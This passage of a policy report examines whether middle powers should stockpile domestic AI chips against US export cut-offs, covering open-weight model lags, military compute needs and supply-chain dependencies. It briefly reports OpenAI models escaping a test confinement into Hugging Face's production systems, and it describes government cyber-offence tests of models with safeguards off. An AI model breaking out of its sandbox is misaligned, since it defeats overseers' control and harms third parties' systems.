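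Foreign governments worried about future cut-offs. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the international reaction was less about Fable than about the precedent. The Next Web (2026) reports that the European Union was negotiating for access with the White House instead of with Anthropic. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the cut-off will push other countries towards open-weight models as well. A future order could cover every strong American model at once, or last a year, and foreign users would then have no Opus 4.8 to fall back on.

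### The insurance argument

The case for keeping domestic chips against such an event has five premises:

1. A foreign government or company can withdraw the models that a state depends on.
2. A usable substitute exists.
3. The state holds the substitute's weights.
4. The state has chips at home to run it.
5. The substitute is good enough for the services that need it.

A domestic stock satisfies only the fourth. The first concerns suppliers, and the second and fifth depend mostly on what foreign developers choose to publish. The third requires only downloading the files and storing them on a hard disk. A government could therefore spend billions on accelerators and remain uninsured if nobody has tested a substitute or adapted the hospital software to work with it.

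The events of June settled the first premise as far as legal power and political will are concerned, but access can also be lost in milder ways. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, distinguishes three risks. The first is that a supplier raises its prices or offers a weaker version, which a customer can mostly deal with if it is able to switch suppliers. The second is that a supplier rations access because it wants its chips for training or for customers at home. Domestic compute helps directly in this case because the shortage is of chips. The third is a complete cut-off, which Leicht considers a nuclear option because it would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. He thinks a state cannot fully protect itself against a cut-off at a bearable cost, but it can run its most sensitive uses in its own secure data centres and help a developer in a dependable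 allied country stay in business, even if that developer is somewhat behind the frontier.

The June order lay somewhere between rationing and a complete cut-off. It removed access to two models, both from one company, and hurt Americans as much as foreigners. A future order may not hurt Americans as much. If American developers learn to verify users' nationality, Washington could cut off foreigners without angering voters and companies at home, and would be under less pressure to reverse the decision quickly.

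Insurance is worth buying if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. The health service in the last section needed 128 H200s to summarise its patient files within eight hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, keeping those chips in reserve all year costs about $2.2 million. If a 19-day cut-off happened once in ten years, each day without the summaries would have to cost the health service about $1.2 million for the reserve to pay for itself. This estimate ignores the value of the chips' work on ordinary days, which could cover much of the price. It also assumes that no other foreign model is available during the cut-off. Other foreign models were available in June, so the reserve would have prevented almost no loss then.

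### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The second premise became true recently. SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on a composite of four tests for each period. Meta's Llama 2, an open model released in 2023, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. A government that bought chips in 2023 as a precaution would have had a poor open model to run on them.

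The newest measurement of the gap is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on an index kept by Artificial Analysis. The lag is the time from the closed model's release to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out |
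|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The first closed model to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, so less than five months after Washington withdrew the original Fable 5, anyone could download a model that scored higher on this index. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, is roughly level with Fable 5 and is American, which is an advantage for governments that distrust Chinese software.

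These lags are the smallest a state would experience, because a downloaded model falls a day further behind each day until a better one can be downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July and about 195 days behind when Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced it. A state could lose access to foreign models at any point in this cycle.

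Other measures of general ability give a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026, and compares the difference in ability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The effect of a lag on what users can do depends on how fast this length is growing:

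closed models' advantage in task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a 4.4-month lead, they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). When the best closed model can handle a twelve-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours.

Tests whose questions are public may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that they lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models for a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data by accident. The private figure is probably the better guide for a ministry, because no benchmark includes its own files and software. With a lag of nine months, the formula gives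 an advantage of about 3.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the service was doing before the cut-off. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models catch up on the older ones at much lower cost. A hospital that began summarising files with a closed model a year ago can therefore do the same work with an open one today. The fifth premise is weaker for users whose competitors have the newest model, such as banks and software companies. It is weaker still in cyber defence, where Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models.

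### Four scenarios for the value of a stock

The gap may not stay at a few months. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best models and open or other cheap alternatives. The last two columns below add illustrative numbers to these scenarios, using the formula above.

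| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Assumed doubling time and lag | Closed models' advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | 12 months, 3 months | 1.2 times |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | 4 months, 3 months | 1.7 times |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | 12 months, 12 months | 2 times |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | 4 months, 12 months | 8 times |

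The same three-month lag costs more when progress is fast, so the two variables are not independent, as Winter-Levy acknowledges.

If progress is slow and the premium is small, a middle-tier stock is ordinary infrastructure. Good open models are easy to get, and both the models and the chips stay useful for years. Washington would gain little from a cut-off, because the target country could replace what it lost. The stock is worth roughly what the country saves by not renting, and has almost no value as insurance.

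A national stock of chips is probably worth most per chip in Transform or Die. Everyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, and models can do much more each year, so what a country gets out of AI depends largely on how much inference it can run. Every other country wants chips too, and foreign suppliers may ration access. The fourth premise is therefore the most likely to fail, and it is the one a government can do something about. But a middle-tier stock cannot serve a whole economy, so a government would have to decide in advance which services come first, and would need to keep buying chips.

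In Tiered Access, the best models go to approved customers, and everyone else waits or uses weaker ones. Because progress is slow, a country can stay in a lower tier for a long time. If it runs open models on domestic chips, it keeps at least the capability of the best weights it has downloaded, whatever foreign suppliers do. The security of its data centres may matter more than their size, because a developer will hesitate to put a restricted model where spies could copy it.

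Governments would most want insurance in the Chokepoint World scenario. Winter-Levy describes a small group of companies whose models others cannot easily copy, and a United States with both the incentive and the capacity to keep the best ones for itself. A cut-off would be most likely and most damaging here, yet domestic inference would replace the smallest share of what was lost. If the foreign models could handle tasks eight times as long as the domestic substitutes could, a domestic stock of chips would keep hospital summaries and tax letters going, but the country's companies would be competing against far better tools. Winter-Levy advises countries in this world to hold something in the supply chain that the United States needs, and a stock of imported chips would not give them that leverage.

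The evidence from 2026 lies between the two fast scenarios. The advantage of closed models is 1.7 based on Mozilla's figures, the same as in the Transform or Die example, and about 3 based on the lag on private tests. The June order was an early sign of Chokepoint World, but Washington reversed it within three weeks.

### Will there be anything to download?

Developers could stop releasing open models. Leicht argues that they struggle to meet revenue targets if they give away their most impressive models, and that China has no obligation to continue once other countries depend on its weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. However, Amazon released an open model, Ergo, as recently as December, so the supply does not depend on China alone.

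If all releases ended tomorrow, the insurance would lose value gradually. A year from now, a state that had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind the successors to the leading closed models of December 2026, if closed models kept improving at their recent pace. At Mozilla's doubling time, closed models could then handle tasks six to seven times as long as the downloaded model could. Services already running on the downloaded model would still work as well as before. The state would have time to find another source, such as the allied fallback developer that Leicht suggests, for which he gives the French company Mistral as an example.

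American restrictions on Chinese weights are a more immediate possibility. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than most people assume, but also a more politically exposed one. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Fable case shows why the idea could return. If finding the flaws in Amazon's report was dangerous enough to justify a worldwide licence requirement, officials will struggle to explain why anyone may download Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked him about this.

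Washington would have a stronger legal basis for restricting weights than it had for restricting remote access. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Such controls would threaten American open models more than Chinese ones, since Commerce could require a licence before Amazon publishes Ergo's successor. Export rules exempt software in wide circulation, so models that people have already downloaded are probably safe. Washington has much less authority over a Chinese company's files on a French government's server. It could more easily forbid American cloud companies to run them. A state with its own chips and its own copy of the model would then be better off than one that rents computing power, although that state might find it harder to buy more American chips.

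Developers may also hold back new models without a government order. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to only a few companies in April 2026, and OpenAI did the same with a cyber model. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects more of this for two reasons besides the risk of misuse. Developers want to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, and they lack the chips to serve everybody.

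Withholding models in this way weakens the insurance, and domestic chips cannot fix that. Raschka's lags are measured only against closed models that the public can use, so the lag behind the real frontier is longer. And if the developers of open models owe part of their speed to distillation, as Leicht believes, they will slow down once access to the strongest models is harder to get. Domestic chips do help with the shortage of compute, because a country that runs its routine work at home can reserve its limited access to foreign models for the few problems that need them.

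### Closed models on local chips

A state could instead ask a closed developer for a copy of its model to run in a secure data centre at home. Leicht recommends such contracts for national security work. The copy would still depend on its supplier for updates, so after a cut-off the state would get no new versions or repairs. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a filter against the bypass that Amazon found, but a copy abroad that no longer received updates would have remained vulnerable to it.

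Even so, an old copy of a frontier model would be worth having for a while. No open-weight model overtook Fable 5 on Raschka's index until 4 November, so for almost five months a government with a copy from June would have had a better model than any it could download.

The copy would also remain subject to American law. The June letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it, so a ministry that held the weights of Fable 5 might have needed a US licence to share them with a hospital in the same city. A contract can give the state the right to keep running the models it already has after deliveries stop, but it cannot bind the Commerce Department.

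## Military and intelligence uses of modest compute

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most users to run their AI in their own country. Their data is secret, and they would need their models most in a crisis, when a foreign supplier might restrict access. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a state that trains and runs defence models on its own soil keeps control of the models, the data and the security of the whole process. Most of this work needs few chips compared with a country's total stock. It is harder to tell whether the models are good enough, because an opponent may have better ones.

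### What runs on a drone and what needs a data centre

A data centre cannot reliably steer an interceptor drone, because the enemy can jam the radio link and the target moves while the signal travels. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine, flies about 5 metres in the tenth of a second a signal takes to cross the Atlantic and return. An autonomous interceptor therefore carries its own recognition model, a small neural network that finds the target in each camera image. A typical network of this kind has about 25 million parameters and does roughly 80 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, it needs 2.4 trillion operations a second, which is about 0.2 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak speed and within the capacity of a chip small enough for a drone.

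Training such a network requires only a small data centre. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as analysing it, so 100 passes over a million images take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could do this in 17 hours at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, or in a few days if the small network used the chip less efficiently. Keeping the footage secret is a better reason than the size of the job to do this work in a guarded domestic facility.

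Armed forces rarely publish how much compute they use, so the jobs in this table are illustrative examples. The rows for Kimi K3 use the earlier estimate that each H200 processes 253 tokens a second, including prompt tokens.

| Task | Where the model runs | Example | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets on video | Drone or vehicle | 30 images a second | One small on-board chip |
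| Training a recognition model | Secure data centre | 1 million images, 100 passes | 1 H100 for 17 hours |
| Finding known objects in satellite images | Data centre or headquarters | 100,000 square kilometres at half-metre resolution | 1 H100 for about 3 minutes |
| Describing the same images with Kimi K3 | Data centre | 1 million image tiles | 1,100 H200s for an hour |
| Summarising intercepted speech with Kimi K3 | Data centre | 10,000 hours of speech a day | 16 H200s |
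| Planning and staff work with Kimi K3 | Data centre | 500 answers in progress at once | 800 H200s |
| Testing the state's own networks | Data centre | 1,000 networks, ten tests each | 26 chips for a year |

The compute needed to search images depends more on the choice of model than on the size of the territory. A small recognition network can search images of an area as large as South Korea for known types of aircraft in minutes. Having a large model, Kimi K3, describe every tile at about 1,000 tokens per tile takes about 20,000 times as much chip time. An intelligence agency would do better to search with the small network first and send only the interesting tiles to the large model.

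Ten thousand hours of recorded speech come to about 120 million tokens of text, and one copy of Kimi K3 on 16 H200s can process about 350 million tokens a day. A separate speech model has to transcribe the recordings first, but these models are small.

Much of military logistics, such as choosing routes for supply trucks, needs no AI chips because conventional software can do it on ordinary processors. Staff work becomes the largest item in the table only if officers use a language model all day. A staff of 5,000 officers keeps 800 chips busy if 500 of them are waiting for an answer at any moment, and would need 4,000 chips if each officer had an agent that wrote for half the working day. A field headquarters that loses its link to the data centre could fall back on a smaller open-weight model running on one server in a truck.

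The estimate for network tests uses prices from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Ten such tests on each of 1,000 networks would cost $460,000, enough to pay for 26 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour.

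Together these jobs would occupy about 1,000 chips on most days, a tenth of the 10,000-chip stock in the earlier example. Even with agents for all 5,000 officers, the total would be less than half of that stock.

### Ukraine and France

In January 2026, Ukraine opened Brave1 Dataroom, a platform where companies train and test military AI models on data from the war. The defence ministry built it with the digital ministry, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the American software company Palantir. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (2026) reports that the platform runs on Palantir's software and opened with visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets, especially Shahed drones. The defence ministry wants systems that can detect and intercept these targets without human intervention.

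More than 100 Ukrainian companies now train models in Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Its recordings cover different weather, times of day and sensors, so a model learns to recognise a drone at night, in fog or against a clear sky. The ministry says that this data makes recognition significantly more accurate, shortens response times and makes autonomous interceptors more effective. These are general statements by the platform's owner, so they are weak evidence of how many more drones Ukraine shoots down.

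If each of 100 companies trained ten models of the size in the table, together they would need about 100 H100s for a week. The number and ownership of the Dataroom's chips do not appear to be public, but almost any national stock of chips could handle this work, whereas footage like Ukraine's is scarce.

Palantir also supplies tools for analysis and planning. *Palantir in Kyiv*, from razomua.media, describes one system that analyses air strikes and another that processes intelligence data. Ukraine's defence minister said in May 2026 that the company's technology helps plan strikes deep inside Russia, according to a report collected in OECD's *Ukraine Deepens AI Defense Cooperation with Palantir* (2026). Ukraine has gained capability by relying more on an American company, but CNAS still counts a Ukrainian defence data platform, presumably the Dataroom, among the world's sovereign AI projects.

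France relies more on domestic suppliers. Its armed forces ministry set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and ordered a classified supercomputer from the French company Orange and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It later signed a framework agreement with Mistral, the French model developer. The ministry can therefore train Mistral's models on secret data, although it still depends on American hardware. CNAS lists a French defence AI programme among the first sovereign projects for a particular industry but reports no results from it. The French case is therefore better evidence of what a middle power can build than of any military benefit.

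### Kimi K3 against the leading closed models

Neither case shows how a weaker model fares against a stronger one. The best public evidence comes from hacking tests, in which government institutes give different models the same task.

The Kimi K3 results mentioned earlier come from Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 they tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack against a network of about 20 machines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two strongest completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, reached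 step 11.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would complete at most one attempt in about 15 percent of such tests. The average number of steps is a more stable measure because every attempt contributes to it, and the gap was also wide on that measure. The institutes' test on flaws in Chrome supports the same conclusion.

The simulated attack was easier than a real one because nobody defended the network, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a way through. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

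AISI's wider study, also from July, measured the gap in months. AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the simulated attacks as closed models released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI considers the result for simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

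### The tests of December 2026

By December, an open-weight model had caught up with the closed models of June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newest model with one of the two models that the US government withheld from foreigners in June. The other results in this table come from the reports discussed below.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
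|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts | – |
| A harder version of it | 1 success | No success | – |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network | No success | No success | 12 of 12 attempts |

The difference between three successes and two is too small to rank the models. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each success cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reduced the model's offensive abilities before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but the model still refused none of AISI's tasks. A state that relies on downloaded models for cyber defence therefore depends on a foreign developer's decisions about what the models should be able to do, even if the state owns all the chips that run them.

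OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network called Zero Energy on every attempt. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design had passed a security review and contained no planned way in. The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, its safeguards were off and no security team was watching.

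AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held. But a steady gap in months can lead to very different results in a contest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Mythos 5 on the smaller network, while on Zero Energy the newest closed model always succeeded and the open one never did. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. By then the closed models will presumably have improved again.

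### Is an adequate model enough in a conflict?

On one view, secure domestic computing capacity for many ordinary tasks is worth more than access to the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states control their own inference and keep investing in basic security, because basic failings still account for most successful intrusions. Similarly, the head of the NCSC said in November that the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). A government can fix many of those weaknesses without a frontier model, if it has enough people to install updates and replace old systems.

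The opposing view is that a lasting gap cancels the benefit. Woodward and Rogoyski say a country is on the "trailing edge" if its opponents attack with frontier models and its own defenders have nothing equivalent. The opponent need not be a country that develops such models. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a coding agent that Anthropic sold to the public against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

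Defenders also find it harder to use AI than attackers do. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace. A defender cannot let an unreliable agent change a hospital's network, whereas an attacker loses little if an agent makes a mistake. More chips would not remove this disadvantage. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) calls the link between building AI infrastructure and cyber defence weak.

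An incident in July 2026 offers some support for both views. OpenAI models meant to be confined to a test reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with the help of open-weight models, although it took real effort. Weaker models therefore helped defend a real network against stronger ones, but only after the stronger ones had got in.

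The comparison with the best closed models can also mislead a middle power, which may not have access to their full capabilities. The institutes tested these models with safeguards off, but the public versions have safeguards on. In June, Chatham House wrote that a small group of companies and public bodies had access to the strongest cyber models, while most other governments did not. A government without that access may have to choose between an open-weight model and a closed one that refuses part of the work.

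Having a weaker model than an opponent matters more for tasks that the opponent's model makes harder. Translating an intercepted radio message does not become harder when the enemy buys a better model, and the same is mostly true of searching satellite images, routing supplies and summarising reports. For these tasks, a secure, adequate domestic model gives most of the benefit of a frontier one, and a few hundred chips can handle much of the workload.

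Target recognition is more adversarial, since Russia can change the shape, colour or flight path of its drones. But Ukraine's best answer is to collect fresh footage and retrain quickly. A frontier language model would not fit on an interceptor, so Ukraine could use one only on the ground. Modest domestic compute therefore suits target recognition too, provided that the state keeps collecting data.

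The value of modest compute for military planning is harder to judge. If both sides plan at human speed, a competent model that is always available may be worth more than a much better one that sometimes goes offline. But if commanders come to rely on AI to react within minutes, the side with the better model could gain an advantage in every exchange. The minister's remark about deep strikes shows that Ukraine uses software for planning, but not how much a better model would add.

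Finding unknown flaws in software is the task that most favours the best model, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. A government that owns no chips can still benefit when Microsoft or Google uses a frontier model to find a flaw in its own product, because the company can send the fix to every customer. But nobody does this for software that a defence ministry has written for itself. The ministry can either show its secret code to a foreign supplier or check the code at home with an open-weight model. If it checks at home, an opponent with the newest closed model may have several months to find flaws that the ministry's model cannot find.

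## Who can withhold, control or destroy the chips

A ministry that runs its own models in its own country doesn't need a foreign developer's servers, but it still depends on the companies that make the chips, write their software and often operate the data center. Most of these companies are American. CNAS tracks more than 170 government-backed infrastructure and model projects. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

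These figures probably understate the dependence. Some projects do not disclose which accelerators they use, and a project with no listed foreign partner can still run on foreign chips. For example, the index names only Korean partners for A.X K1, but SK Telecom trained it on Nvidia H200s. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres at home to escape American cloud companies only shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology. That can still be worthwhile, because a cut-off does much more harm at some layers than at others.

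| Dependency | Who could cut it | When the effect begins | Do installed chips keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | United States, or anyone who blockades Taiwan | Months | Yes, but they age |
| Replacement parts | Chip and server makers, or their governments | Months | Most of them |
| Software updates | Nvidia and other suppliers | Months, sooner for some subscriptions | Mostly |
| Cloud operator | The company | Minutes to days | Yes, but the host may be locked out |
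| Foreign law over the operator | The operator's home government | Hours to days | Yes, but the host may be locked out |
| Electricity | Grid operator, fuel supplier or attacker | When backup power runs out | Only once power returns |
| Physical safety | Attacker | At once | No, if destroyed |

### New chips and American export rules

The US government can refuse export licences for advanced chips, including many made abroad with American technology. If it stopped all deliveries to a country, the chips already there would keep running as before. But if world compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the country's share of it would fall to 38 percent of its original level after one year and 15 percent after two.

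Middle powers have had to plan around three American policies in less than two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were to get almost nothing. Every other country, including Switzerland, Poland, India and the UAE, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Companies that met security conditions could import more under separate allowances. The basic cap was about as large as Singapore's stock today, enough for specialised inference and most narrow training but not for serving a large economy.

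The caps never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it. The rule now in force, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally withdrew the earlier rule only on 19 November 2026.

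The new rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. It also restores earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include China, Russia, Vietnam and the Gulf states. The rule has no tiers or national caps, and most other middle powers can ordinarily buy without a licence.

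Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a licence for the five newly listed countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Amazon could therefore install chips in São Paulo more easily than the Brazilian government could buy the same chips. The exemption gives Brazil a quicker way to host compute but steers it towards American-owned chips.

The rule also restricts what owners anywhere can do with chips they already have. A data centre needs a licence to receive advanced chips if the parties know that it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number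 of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The requirement still applies if the owner finds Chinese customers only after the chips arrive, and putting American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid it.

American policy used to be more permissive. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the older position to a 2009 opinion that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. A French or Indian data centre could therefore rent its American chips to Chinese companies without a licence. It now needs American permission to do so on a large scale.

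The rule requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including hidden Chinese ownership. Its official summary lists no requirement to verify each chip's location electronically. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed such a requirement. Verification could help an honest buyer by making US officials less worried about smuggling, but it would also give the supplier ongoing information about a foreign government's stock of chips.

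Washington is also trying to increase AI exports. Under the American AI Exports Program, which opened for applications in April 2026, groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell foreign countries complete packages of chips, cloud services and models. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) quotes the administration's argument that real sovereignty means "owning and using best in class technology". A package may be the fastest way for a small country to get a working system. But if American companies supply the chips, cloud services and models, the US government can interfere with all three.

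The policy has also changed faster than countries can build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an AI data centre in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, not counting delays from the war with Iran, and that its chips usually arrive near the end of that period. A project approved there in January 2025 would be due to open in November 2026, under the third policy since its approval.

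### Spare parts and software

Accelerators break often enough for spare parts to matter. Meta reported in 2024 that its training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. At that rate, there would be about nine such faults per 100 chips in a year. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because operators can clear some faults by restarting or repairing a chip.

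The next table shows how many of 10,000 chips would still work if none were replaced. It uses Meta's rate as a pessimistic case and an assumed rate of 3 percent as a milder one.

| Chips lost each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,700 | 9,130 | 8,590 |
| 9% | 9,100 | 7,540 | 6,240 |

These numbers hold only if technicians can take working chips out of broken servers and use them elsewhere. Most large AI servers hold eight GPUs. At the higher failure rate, more than half of the servers would have at least one failed chip within a year, and the remaining chips in a server might not have enough memory for the model it was running. A state without its own repair staff could therefore lose capacity much faster than the table shows. A state that bought 11,000 chips and kept 1,000 as spares could maintain 10,000 for one year at the higher rate or three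 years at the lower one.

A government that has downloaded a model, a serving program such as vLLM and the necessary drivers can keep using them even if the supplier stops sending updates. Some commercial software needs a current subscription or regular contact with a licence server, but a government can check for this before it buys.

Going without updates becomes a problem when someone finds a security flaw or a new model needs functions that the old drivers lack. The state also misses later speed gains, like the software improvements that raised vLLM's output by almost half. Open-source developers could continue some of this work, but they cannot rewrite the closed parts of Nvidia's software.

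Some governments also fear that suppliers could disable chips with a hidden "kill switch". CNAS suggests these fears may be overblown, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no such switch. A state can reduce the risk by keeping its most important servers off the internet, since a remote command could not easily reach them.

Skilled staff may be harder to replace than software, and a state that lost them would lose much of its computing capacity even if it kept all its chips. *Sovereign Compute*, an essay by the founder of an infrastructure company, argues that governments underestimate how hard it is to keep thousands of chips of different makes and ages running. Some chips develop faults that produce wrong results without an error message. The founder's company works on such problems and so has an interest in stressing them, but SK Telecom's engineers did triple the speed of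 their chips.

### Operators and the laws they follow

Abu Dhabi's government has a "sovereign AI cloud" with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and a budget of $3.54 billion. It is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. According to CNAS, the American company Oracle provides and operates the cloud on infrastructure from the Emirati group G42. If Oracle stopped operating it, Abu Dhabi would still have the chips but might not have the passwords, software or engineers to run them.

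An operator can cut off a customer much faster than a chip maker can. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, although India had not adopted them. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi. The case did not involve AI chips, but it shows that a foreign company can stop serving a customer because of laws that do not apply in the customer's own country.

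The host state can respond by taking over the data centre, since it controls the site and the police who guard it. The takeover would be slow unless the state's own engineers already had access, and it might break American rules. The November rule covers exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil and transfers within them, so a Malaysian ministry that took chips from an American company would presumably need an American licence to hold them legally. The American government could not easily get the chips back, but it could refuse to license any more.

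Foreign law can also expose data without interrupting the service. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets courts and law enforcement demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. *Sovereign Compute* reports that Microsoft's subsidiary in France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data stored in the country would stay out of reach of American authorities.

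Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated while the chips work on it, so even the cloud company should not be able to read it. CNAS reports that at least two American cloud companies offer this in Brazil, India, South Africa and elsewhere, although it costs more than ordinary cloud computing. It would help a hospital that worries about disclosure, but the operator could still switch off the machines.

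### Electricity and the strikes of March 2026

The host government can usually do more about electricity than about any other dependency. Judging by the European Union's planned gigafactories, a stock of 10,000 processors might need 13 to 18 megawatts. A government can give a site of that size priority during a shortage, and generators can keep it running through a short power cut. Developers waiting for a grid connection also build their own gas-fired plants. These can keep a site running when the grid fails, but a country that imports its gas then depends on the gas supplier. If a power failure doesn't damage the equipment, the chips can resume work when the power returns.

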